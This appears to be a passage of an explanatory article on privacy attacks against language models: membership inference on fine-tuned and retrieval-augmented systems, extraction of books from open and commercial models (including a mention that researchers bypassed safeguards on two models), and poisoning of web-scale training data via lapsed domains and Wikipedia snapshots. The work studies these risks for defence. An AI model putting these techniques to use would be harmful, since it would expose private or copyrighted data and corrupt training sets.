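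Mistakes help reveal membership because training pushes hardest on correct tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Each training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it, so the push is 0.05 when p is 0.95 and 0.95 when p is 0.05. Only texts in the training set get this direct push. For a small GPT-2 model tuned on Wikipedia text, Ilić and colleagues measured how often tuning had moved the correct token up the model's ranking. Where the tuned model's top guess was wrong, the correct token had moved up 69% of the time for members and 52% for non-members. Where the top guess was right, the figures were 32% and 28%.

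In a smaller trial with a larger GPT-2 model, the AUC was 0.895 using the wrong guesses and 0.797 using the right ones. The exact formula mattered less, since the share of upward shifts alone gave an AUC of 0.904, slightly better than the ratio.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In its headline result, EZ-MIA found 82.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens each and used another 10,000 from the same source as non-members. They trained for three passes over the data and kept the version that did best on separate validation text, so they had not deliberately overfitted the model.

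The model was the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and dates from 2019. Larger models were easier to attack, but the fine-tuning method made a bigger difference than model size.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular cheaper method, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. If W₀ is a table of original weights, the tuned model uses

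W = W₀ + B × A

where A and B are much narrower tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, full fine-tuning can adjust about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 16, the width of the narrow tables, adjusts about 131,000. This leaves less room to store the details of individual records. The table shows the share of XSum members that EZ-MIA found.

| Model | Full, 1% FPR | LoRA, 1% FPR | Full, 0.1% FPR | LoRA, 0.1% FPR |
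|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

The results for the fully tuned Llama-2 are strong enough to be useful even when members are rare. If 100 of 100,000 candidates were members, an attacker using the stricter threshold would flag about 98 members and 100 non-members, so about half of the flagged candidates would be members.

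Attacks can work better on other LoRA-tuned models than on LoRA-tuned GPT-2, where the result was hardly better than guessing. On AG News, a set of short news items, EZ-MIA found 46.7% of members in a LoRA-tuned Llama-2, more than the 39.4% it found in a fully tuned GPT-2. On medical abstracts, it found 46.4% in a LoRA-tuned DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters.

LoRA may also leak less partly because the model learns less. Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) for both methods, although practitioners usually choose a higher one for LoRA. As Chen and colleagues lowered LoRA's rank, their attack found fewer members at a 1% false positive rate, and the tuned model's perplexity on the task also got worse.

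| Fine-tuning of Pythia 2.8B | Members found | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14.6% | 3.49 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 7.4% | 3.77 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.8% | 3.82 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 2.9% | 3.88 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

Chen and colleagues also cite work suggesting that LoRA is not a robust defence once both methods have to produce an equally useful model.

### How far the EZ-MIA results carry over

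The largest and newest model that Ilić and colleagues tested was Qwen3-14B, which they tuned with LoRA. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack found 7.4% of members on German web text, 6.5% on medical abstracts and 3.4% on emails from the energy company Enron. They report no result for full fine-tuning of a model that size.

The attack performed poorly on emails for every model. Even on DistilGPT2, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned in full, the true positive rate was only 1.7%, although the AUC was 0.755. The attack could rank members above non-members fairly well on average but could not identify individual emails with confidence. One possible reason is that emails quote each other and repeat the same notices, so some non-members contain text that the model did train on. The study does not test this explanation, which could also apply to company correspondence because it repeats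 text in the same way.

The attacks also became less effective as the training set grew. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and LoRA, the AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 training passages to 0.724 with 250,000. Training for more passes over the same data made the attacks more effective. In the trial with GPT-2-XL, the true positive rate rose from 54.1% after one pass to 90.2% after three. Limiting training to a single pass therefore reduces the exposure but doesn't remove it.

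EZ-MIA takes little computation because it needs only one pass of the text through the tuned model and one through the base model, with no extra training. But the attacker needs the tuned model's token probabilities for a text of their choice, and needs to know whether the model's top prediction for each token was right. A chatbot's replies don't include this information. The base model also has to be a good match for the tuned model. Using DistilGPT2 as the reference for GPT-2-XL lowered the AUC from 0.895 to 0.789.

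Ilić and colleagues point out that the attacker needs no samples of the training data. But the attacker still needs a threshold, and to know that it gives a 1% false positive rate, they need similar texts that they are sure were not in the training data. An outsider may find it hard to collect enough genuine hospital notes for this. Differences in text length can also make the calibration less accurate. In the GPT-2-XL trial, the non-members that the attack wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for non-members overall.

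### Comparing losses a few words at a time

Chen and colleagues also compare the fine-tuned model with the base model, but they use every token. They object to averaging over a text because a few specialist words that appear throughout the fine-tuning data can dominate the average, and fine-tuning makes the model much better at predicting those words in members and non-members alike. Among 10 million tokens, they found the clearest difference between the two groups in the words that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did. Fine-tuning had lowered the probability of these words in both groups, but by less in members.

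Their attack, window-based comparison (WBC), therefore ignores the size of each improvement. The attacker slides a window of w consecutive tokens along the text and counts how often the tuned model has the lower total loss:

T(w) = share of windows in which base loss > tuned loss

Suppose the improvements on six consecutive tokens of a non-member are +6.0, −0.2, −0.3, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. The average is +0.82, entirely because of one specialist word, and the tuned model does better in only one of the five overlapping two-token windows. For a member with improvements of +0.3, +0.2, −0.1, +0.4, +0.1 and +0.2, the average is only +0.18, but the tuned model does better in all five windows. An attack based on averages would therefore wrongly rank the non-member as more likely to be a member. The full attack instead calculates the share of windows in which the tuned model does better, and averages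 that share over ten window sizes between 2 and 40 tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested WBC on eleven datasets, each with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. On average, it found 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the strongest earlier attack. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it found 2.6% of members in the educational texts. They also ran a blind baseline that used only the words in each text. Its AUC was close to chance, between 0.49 and 0.51, on the six datasets of synthetic text, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the results on those datasets, although they explained many of the early results on pre-trained models.

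The results varied widely between models. The table gives WBC's results on the educational texts after full fine-tuning.

| Model | AUC | Members found at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.505 | 1.3% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 0.673 | 4.8% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.833 | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.942 | 46.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.961 | 56.6% |

Differences in the texts and training details, rather than in the attacks, must explain most of the gap between the GPT-2 result and EZ-MIA's 82.6%. Both teams also tried the same simple attack, which compares a model's average loss with the base model's. On GPT-2, its AUC was 0.961 in Ilić and colleagues' XSum test and 0.505 in Chen and colleagues' test. A developer therefore can't infer a tuned model's risk from its name and size, and would need to test the model itself.

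WBC also works much better on long texts than on short ones. When Chen and colleagues cut their samples from 512 tokens to 64, its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 13.5% to 1.9%. The attack needs token-level losses from both models, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes it impractical in many real settings.

### A clinical model that leaked little

None of these experiments used a model that a hospital might deploy. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested a model closer to that, Llemr, which is open-source and answers questions about a patient's electronic health record. Its developers fine-tuned it on records from MIMIC-IV, a large research database of de-identified hospital data. The study took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data and 10,000 from its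 evaluation data.

The plain loss attack had an AUC of 0.539 and found 1.46% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Since a real attacker would rarely know the exact wording of the questions and answers, the researchers also had a chatbot reword them and used the average loss of the reworded versions. This worked about equally well, with an AUC of 0.540 and 1.59% of members found. Nemecek and colleagues call the leakage limited but measurable.

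All the study's attacks score text with the tuned model alone, without comparing the scores with a base model's, so its results are reassuring only about crude attacks. On XSum, a LoRA-tuned Llama-2 also looked fairly safe under the plain loss attack, with an AUC of 0.579 and a true positive rate of 1.9%, but EZ-MIA, which uses a base model for comparison, found 17.6% of members in the same model. The Llemr results don't show whether such a comparison would reveal as much.

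The small signal may not come from memorization. The researchers used the developers' existing split between training and evaluation data, and they acknowledge the known limitations of choosing members after the fact. A slight difference in the kinds of questions the two sets contain could be enough to produce an AUC of 0.54. It could also explain why rewording the questions made no difference, since a reworded question is still the same kind of question. A blind baseline would help settle this.

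However, the figures are for single question-and-answer pairs, and one patient may have many. If a patient had 20 pairs, averaging their scores would raise an AUC of 0.54 to about 0.67, assuming the scores are normally distributed and each pair gives independent evidence. Pairs about the same patient are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a patient's risk could still be higher than the risk for one pair.

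### Documents the model never trained on

Many organizations use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) instead of fine-tuning a model on their documents. In RAG, the system looks up relevant documents when a user asks a question. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) describe the usual design in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*. The operator splits each document into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts each question the same way, finds the few chunks with the most similar numbers, and puts their text into the language model's prompt along with the question.

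For retrieval systems, a member is a document in the retrieval database. Suppose someone has a copy of a draft merger agreement and asks a law firm's AI assistant about an unusual clause in it. If the assistant describes the clause correctly, the firm probably has the agreement on file. If it says it doesn't know, the firm probably doesn't have the agreement, or has blocked that user from retrieving it. *E-MIA* (2026) makes the related point that an attacker may be able to infer whether a document is in the collection or retrievable even if the system never quotes it.

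Attacks on retrieved documents can work even if the language model has learned nothing from them, because the text is in its prompt while it writes the answer. The size of the pre-training corpus and the number of training passes make no difference, and if the operator deletes a document from the database, the system can no longer retrieve it. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, therefore argue that the weakness of attacks on pre-trained models does not show much about how well they work on retrieval systems. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the threats to these systems, still explains the attacks partly by memorization.

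### Asking the system directly

Anderson and colleagues asked the system directly whether a text appeared in its context, pasting the whole text into the question and telling the system to answer yes or no. They tested this on medical questions from patients and on Enron emails. They put 8,000 randomly chosen texts from each collection in the database and kept 2,000 out. Each test took one question and needed only the system's answer.

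The system retrieved over 95% of the members, so most of the errors came from the language model's answers. The researchers then added an instruction for the model to refuse questions about what its context contained. The table shows the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, before and after this change.

| Texts and model | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, Flan-UL2 | 100% / 61% | 67% / 2% |
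| Medical, Llama 3 8B | 95% / 20% | 9% / 0% |
| Medical, Mistral 7B | 42% / 10% | 11% / 1% |
| Emails, Flan-UL2 | 100% / 56% | 77% / 4% |
| Emails, Llama 3 8B | 78% / 30% | 42% / 4% |
| Emails, Mistral 7B | 61% / 17% | 52% / 6% |

Without the instruction, a "yes" was weak evidence. Flan-UL2 answered "yes" for every member but also for most non-members, so a "yes" multiplied the odds of membership by less than two. The instruction reduced the number of members found, as Anderson and colleagues intended, but it reduced false positives by even more. With the instruction, a "yes" from Flan-UL2 on the medical texts multiplied the odds by more than 30, so an attacker looking for one particular record would be better off with the defended system.

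Anderson and colleagues also tried a version that uses the probability of the "yes" or "no" token. It found between 22% and 85% of members with no false positives in the test samples. But for this version they trained a set of classifiers on texts whose membership they already knew, which an outsider could rarely do.

### Asking about the contents instead

Anderson and colleagues ask the system directly whether a text is in its context, and such questions are easy to spot. When Naseh and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for suspicious questions, it flagged all the ones in this style. Naseh and colleagues' interrogation attack instead uses questions that an ordinary user might ask.

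The attacker has one language model write a short summary of the document and 30 yes-or-no questions about its contents. A second model, with the document in front of it, writes the correct answers. The attacker then puts the questions to the target system, each with the summary attached to help it find the right document. For n questions, the score is

score = (number right − λ × number of "I don't know" answers) / n

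where λ sets the penalty for not knowing. With λ at 1, a system that gets 24 of 30 questions right and doesn't know 4 scores 0.67. One that gets 12 right and doesn't know 14 scores −0.07.

Naseh and colleagues tested this on four language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and three collections of scientific and medical documents. They used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each collection. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack found 26% to 91% of members and cost less than two cents per document. The GPT-4o filter flagged only 1.2% of the attack's questions.

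The main weakness is that the language model may answer a question correctly without the document. Naseh and colleagues found that this happened often. One of the paper's example questions is whether spherical robots typically have a sealed outer shell, which a model could easily get right without the document. The problem should be smaller for private documents, since the terms of an unpublished contract, for example, are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

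Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, get more information from each question by making it open-ended. Their attack, MEntA, splits each answer into sentences and uses a small model to check whether the document supports them. For example, a document containing "Patients received 500 mg twice daily" supports the answer "The dose was 1 g a day", even though the two share few words. An answer counts as evidence of membership if the document supports at least one of its sentences, and as evidence against membership if the system answers that it doesn't know.

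The table compares the three attacks. The figures for the direct question come from different texts and models, so only the other two rows are roughly comparable.

| Attack | Questions per document | Members found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues' direct question | 1 | 42–100% | 10–61% |
| Naseh and colleagues' interrogation attack | 30 | 26–91% | 1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues' MEntA | 5 | 31–91% | 1% |

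Nguyen and colleagues also ran the interrogation attack with only five questions, and in 11 of 12 settings it found no members at a 1% false positive rate. This result reflects the number of questions more than the method. A system that answered at random would get all five yes-or-no questions right about 3% of the time, so even a perfect score would not be convincing enough at that threshold. With its intended 30 questions, the interrogation attack does about as well as MEntA. MEntA's advantage is that it needs fewer questions, which matters if the operator limits how many a user can ask.

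### Near-copies, long prompts and agent memory

These tests may have been easier for the attacker than a real database would be, because Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the non-members from the database. A law firm's database, for example, might hold twenty drafts of the same agreement. If an attacker tests a twenty-first draft that the firm has never seen, the system can answer most of the questions from the other twenty. The attacker will then wrongly conclude that the draft is on file, although they will have correctly learned that the firm is working on the agreement.

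*DCMI* (2025) tries to correct for such similar documents. The attacker asks about the text, asks again about a slightly altered version, and subtracts one result from the other. Similar documents should support both versions about equally, while an exact match should support the original much more. The neighbourhood attack uses the same idea. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of DCMI in which the attacker asks two questions and sees only the answers. Its AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, depending mostly on the language model.

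A system's prompt can also contain text that did not come from a database, such as worked examples that show the model how to do a task. Naseh and colleagues cite earlier attacks that use token probabilities to test whether a text is among these examples, and others that look for a text in a very long prompt.

An AI agent that saves notes from conversations and looks them up later also uses retrieval, so the same kind of questioning could in principle show whether a particular note is in its memory. The experiments described here did not test agents. An attacker would also need access to an agent whose memory includes other people's conversations, because an agent that keeps each user's notes separate could not retrieve anyone else's.

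## Whether membership leads to the text itself

Warnings that membership inference exposes proprietary data combine three things an attacker might gain. The attacker might confirm that a developer trained on a document the attacker already has, learn what kinds of data the developer used, or recover text the attacker has never seen. Only the third would leak the text itself, and a membership test can't do that alone because the attacker needs the text to run the test.

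An attacker who has almost all of a text may be able to infer a small missing part. Suppose a supplier has a copy of a rival's contract with the price blacked out. The supplier could fill in each plausible price and see which version the model predicts best. This is a form of attribute inference, and it works only if the gap is small. There may be 10,000 plausible prices, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a missing passage of 50 tokens could be filled in about 10²²⁵ ways. For a gap that long, the attacker needs a way to generate likely candidates, and the obvious source is the model itself.

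### A publisher tests its own books

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, looked for signs that OpenAI had trained its models on books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded. They had legal copies of 34 books, with some text free online and the rest behind a paywall. Their test, DE-COP, gives the model a real paragraph mixed with paraphrases of it, and the model must pick the original. If a model does better on books published before its training data ends than on later ones, it may have trained on the older books.

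Rosenblat and colleagues found that GPT-4o separated older books from newer ones with an AUC of 0.82 on paywalled text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model, showed relatively more recognition of the public text. The study covers few books, only 26 for GPT-4o, and the 95% confidence interval for that model's AUC is 0.60 to 0.96.

Splitting the books by date also has the same problem as WikiMIA, since newer books discuss newer software. As a partial check, Rosenblat and colleagues ran the same quiz on GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ends at the same time. If dates alone explained the result, the smaller model should have shown some of the same pattern, but its AUC was 0.56. This is some reassurance, though a smaller model may be worse at using such clues, and GPT-4o Mini's confidence interval, 0.28 to 0.83, overlaps much of GPT-4o's.

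Even a firm positive result would not show how OpenAI got the text. Writing for O'Reilly Media, Tim O'Reilly wondered whether OpenAI had used LibGen, a library of pirated books, as Meta reportedly had, but the same passages could have reached the training data through other websites. The publisher supplied every paragraph in the quiz, so the study might support a complaint or a licensing claim, but it would not give anyone text they didn't already have.

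### What a competitor can learn

A rival developer is more likely to want to know what a model was trained on than to want the text of a particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, show how much of this can be learned from the model itself. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Some of the models, including the Llama and Pythia families, are known to have trained on Books3. The developers of DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had not disclosed whether they used it. All three gave distinctive passages such high probabilities that Cooper and colleagues conclude the models trained on at least parts of some of the same books.

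A competitor would learn something about the developer's sources from that, but not which collection the text came from. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a few passages from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, and the model had probably learned them elsewhere.

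A list of detected books does not reveal how much of each source the developer used, how they filtered it, or how many times they trained on it. A competitor also has to think of a source and obtain a sample before testing for it. The technique might be most useful for detecting a licensed collection. If a data vendor sent a competitor a free sample, a test on many of its documents could suggest that another developer had bought the collection. The competitor would then know which collection to buy, but would still have to pay for the full text. This is useful commercial intelligence, but it is far less than replicating the model, which IBM warns competitors might do.

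### Sorting recited text from invented text

The 2021 attack on GPT-2 is the closest membership inference comes to recovering text the attacker has not seen. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes the attack, which had two stages.

1. The researchers had GPT-2 generate 200,000 passages in each of three ways. Most of the output was invented, but some of it repeated training text.
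2. They ranked the passages with six membership scores, including the plain loss and the zlib score, and picked 100 from each of the 18 combinations of generation method and score.

They then checked the 1,800 selected passages by searching the web and getting help from OpenAI, which had the training data. Of these passages, 604 were from the training data.

Among passages generated in the simplest way, 9 of the 100 selected by plain loss were genuine, compared with 59 of the 100 selected by the zlib score. GPT-2 produced a lot of repetitive text, which ranked high on plain loss but not on the zlib score. The better membership test therefore found over six times as many genuine passages for the same amount of checking, which supports the "building block" description.

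The membership test recovered no text, since the model had already output every genuine passage before the ranking began. The test helps an attacker tell those passages from invented ones, and how useful that is depends on what other checks are available. An attacker can use a search engine to check a suspected web page, but a suspected private email has no public copy to compare it with, so a membership score may be the only evidence that it is real.

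The low detection rates on pre-trained models do not rule out this use. Those rates are for typical members, most of which the model could never reproduce, whereas the second stage only has to distinguish reproduced training text from text the model made up. Reproduced text probably gives a stronger signal. But made-up text is harder to reject than ordinary non-members, because the model tends to assign high probability to text it generated.

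False positives matter greatly at this stage. Suppose 1% of 200,000 generated passages are genuine, and a test finds a fifth of those. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 400 genuine passages and 198 invented ones, so about two-thirds of the flags are right. With a rate of 1%, it flags 1,980 invented passages, and only 17% of the flags are right. Ilić and colleagues suggest that EZ-MIA could help here, but they measured detection on texts already in hand, not how much new text an attacker could recover.

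### Likely members that the model would not produce

If membership scores reliably predicted what an attacker can extract, the texts with the highest scores should be among the easiest to extract. Hayes and colleagues tested this on a 140-million-parameter model trained once on about 7 million texts. They ranked texts with LiRA and took the 1,000 with the highest scores. Of these, 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from a random selection.

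They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. For the easiest member, that probability was about 1 in 100,000 per attempt. If q is the probability of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.9 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 2.3 / q

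With q = 0.00001, n is about 230,000 attempts, as Hayes and colleagues report. They give the negative log-probability of this text as about 5, which matches that q only if the logarithm is base 10. With natural logarithms, a value of 5 would mean only about 340 attempts.

Generating 230,000 short continuations from such a small model takes little compute, but identifying the right one is harder. A membership test with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 230 of them. This text was also the easiest of the 713 members, and the attacker already had its first 50 tokens.

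### Why detection and extraction come apart

Membership inference tries to detect how training changed a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is after training. Suppose a model that has not trained on a text gives each of its last 50 tokens a probability of 0.10, and training raises this to 0.12. Together, those tokens become about 9,000 times as probable, which could be strong evidence of membership if the loss varies little between models. But their combined probability has only risen from 10⁻⁵⁰ to about 10⁻⁴⁶, which is still too low for anyone to ever see the model produce them.

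Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, found a similar gap in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They compared books the model had trained on with matched books it had not. In their tests on 50-token passages, a passage showed evidence of memorization if the model's probability of producing it was above a threshold between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 2 × 10²¹ attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the passage. They therefore propose calling a text extractable only if there is valid evidence of memorization and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

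Text can also be easy to extract but hard to classify as a member. For example, a famous speech might appear on forty pages of a web corpus. Each of LiRA's reference models trains on a random half of the corpus, so a model that misses one copy will usually have trained on about twenty others. Models trained with and without that copy will predict the speech about equally well, so LiRA will find little evidence that the copy was a member. Yet the repetition may enable every model to reproduce the speech.

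This may explain part of Hayes and colleagues' result. The texts most vulnerable to LiRA tended to be longer and to contain rarer words. Unusual text can be easy to identify as training data and still be very hard for a model to reproduce. Heavily repeated text is the best candidate for extraction, but it is unlikely to appear in LiRA's top 1,000.

The model was also small and trained on its data only once. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, the comparison of four attacks described earlier, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) found that extraction was more successful with larger models and with more repetition in the training data. The small-model experiment is therefore good evidence that a text can be a likely member even when it can't be extracted, but it doesn't show that membership scores are useless for finding repeated text in a model with 70 billion parameters.

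### Books in open-weight models

For some books, researchers can now extract far more than scattered passages from large models. In the study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. The table shows how much of two books lay in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta over its use of their books.

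| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

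All three models trained on Books3, which contains both books, so membership is the same in every row, but the amount of text the model can reproduce differs. Most models memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 were extractable, although the model memorized a few titles almost completely.

These figures measure memorization and do not describe a practical way to steal a book. As Cooper and colleagues point out, someone using this method to copy a book would already need at least half of it to supply the prompts. Some passages would also take around a thousand attempts, and the attacker would have no way to tell which output was correct. The result also depends heavily on how much text the attacker already has. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50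 tokens at a time, and nearly 80% when prompted with 800.

This kind of measurement prompts the model with known training text, which an attacker may not have. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes such measurements as a loose upper bound on what an adversary could recover, and attacks made without the training data, like the one on GPT-2, as a loose lower bound. The 50-token result for *Beloved* is not a strict upper limit, since longer prompts reveal much more.

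Cooper and colleagues showed that an attacker needs only a few of the opening words of *Harry Potter* to get a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages from Llama 3.1 70B. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case, and it did not involve a membership test.

### Books in commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. In single runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 produced the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.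 Newer models have since replaced all four.

The results for other books were usually much lower. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of a book. The exceptions included two copyrighted books that they extracted almost in full from Claude.

The researchers chose most of their targets from the books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily. A measurement on an open model helped them choose what to extract from closed ones, which resembles the stepping-stone argument. But the measurement showed how readily Llama reproduced each book, not just whether the book was in its training data. Both *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* are members, so a perfect membership test would not have shown the researchers which one to try. Anyone could also have guessed that a famous book was a good target.

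An unpublished memo is a much less promising target than either book. The training data probably contains few copies of it, and an outsider may not know how it begins. Confidential text that recurs across a company's files, such as a standard contract, could be more exposed if the company fine-tunes a model on all of them.

### Counting text that is nearly right

Counting only exact matches understates the risk, because a thief seldom needs a perfect copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, also counted continuations that differed from the original by up to five tokens out of 50. A passage has a vast number of these near-copies, and estimating their total probability by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The new method searches only the most probable continuations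 and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. This gives a minimum value for the total probability, using about as much computation as 20 samples.

The table shows the share of Wikipedia passages from the training data that Cooper and colleagues could extract from OLMo 2 32B.

| What counts as extraction | Exact match | Up to five token changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces the passage by always choosing its most probable next token | 0.61% | 1.62% |
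| The model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it per attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates were close to zero on newer Wikipedia text that the model had not trained on, so general predictability is unlikely to explain much of the increase. How alarming the 2.57% rate is depends on the attacker. By the same formula as before, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per attempt needs about 2,300 attempts for a 90% chance of success, although a more systematic search can sometimes find such a passage at once.

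Model size again made a large difference. For *The Great Gatsby*, the number of extractable passages rose from 240 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to 535 with 13 billion parameters and 4,324 with 70 billion. With the largest model, an exact-match test would have missed 1,606 passages, of which 1,289 had no chance of appearing word for word under the sampling method used. The near-copies often differed from the original only in trivial ways, such as a space after a dash. For one passage, the chance of a near-copy was 86%.

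Hayes and colleagues counted only exact matches in their extraction test, so an attacker who accepts small errors might need fewer than 230,000 attempts. Nobody has repeated the test counting near-copies, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

### When extraction proves membership

In much of this work, researchers first get a model to reproduce a passage and then conclude that the passage was in its training data, which is the reverse of the stepping-stone argument. Reproduction can be stronger evidence than an ordinary membership score, since a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance.

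Short or famous passages are less convincing evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did for 7.54% of passages from its training data. The false positive rate, calculated from passages it had not trained on, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. That share may be an underestimate if the comparison passages came from newer articles, which tend to be harder to predict.

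The prompt can also supply the text. A capable model told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues found a subtler version of this problem in an existing test, which searches for a prompt that is shorter than the target sentence and makes the model produce it. The test succeeded on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

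Their remedy is to score the suspect passage alongside N comparable passages that the model did not train on, using exactly the same procedure. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of comparison passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 comparison passages score at least as high as a passage from the novelist's book, p is 0.005. As with other membership tests, this p-value is valid only if the comparison passages are well matched. A prompt that reveals the answer raises the comparison scores too, so it doesn't create false evidence of memorization.

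The method can support an accusation against a developer but cannot clear one. If the model doesn't reproduce the novelist's chapters, they may still have been in its training data. The model may not have memorized them, or it may have memorized them but not reproduced them in response to the prompts tried.

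## Whether membership helps someone poison a model

A membership test gives information about data that a developer has already used, which a poisoner can no longer alter. Suppose someone wants a company's next chatbot to recommend a worthless medicine. They need to know of a source that the company will collect from and have a way to get text into it. Once the company releases the chatbot, they would also like to know whether it was trained on their text.

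Membership inference can help a poisoner choose which sources to try, because a developer that trained on a certain forum last year may well do so again, but it doesn't give anyone the power to alter those sources. It is most useful at the end of the attack, when the poisoner can use an exact copy of the planted text to test whether the model was trained on it.

A poisoner learns least from hints about the sources they could tamper with. Strangers can write on forums, wikis and their own websites, and anyone can guess that developers collect text from the large ones. The sources that developers keep secret, such as licensed archives, are mostly closed to strangers. A poisoner who discovers that a model was trained on a newspaper's paid archive still can't add an article to that archive.

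### Sources that anyone can look up

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker with little skill, little money and no inside information could get harmful data into a large training set. For several well-known datasets, the attacker doesn't have to guess which parts of the web the dataset's users will collect, because the publishers release the list of web addresses.

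The datasets most exposed in this way pair images with captions. Their publishers distribute the images' web addresses rather than the images, so everyone who uses a dataset downloads the images from sites that may have changed hands. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. The researchers bought a few lapsed domains to count visitors and served no images from them. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time.

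Wikipedia matters more for language models. Developers train on periodic snapshots of it, which are taken on a public schedule. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is present when the snapshot copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the public record of edits that an attacker could have put malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They made no edits, and they expected editing limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. The estimate was higher for 22 Wikipedias in other languages, whose snapshots are more predictable.

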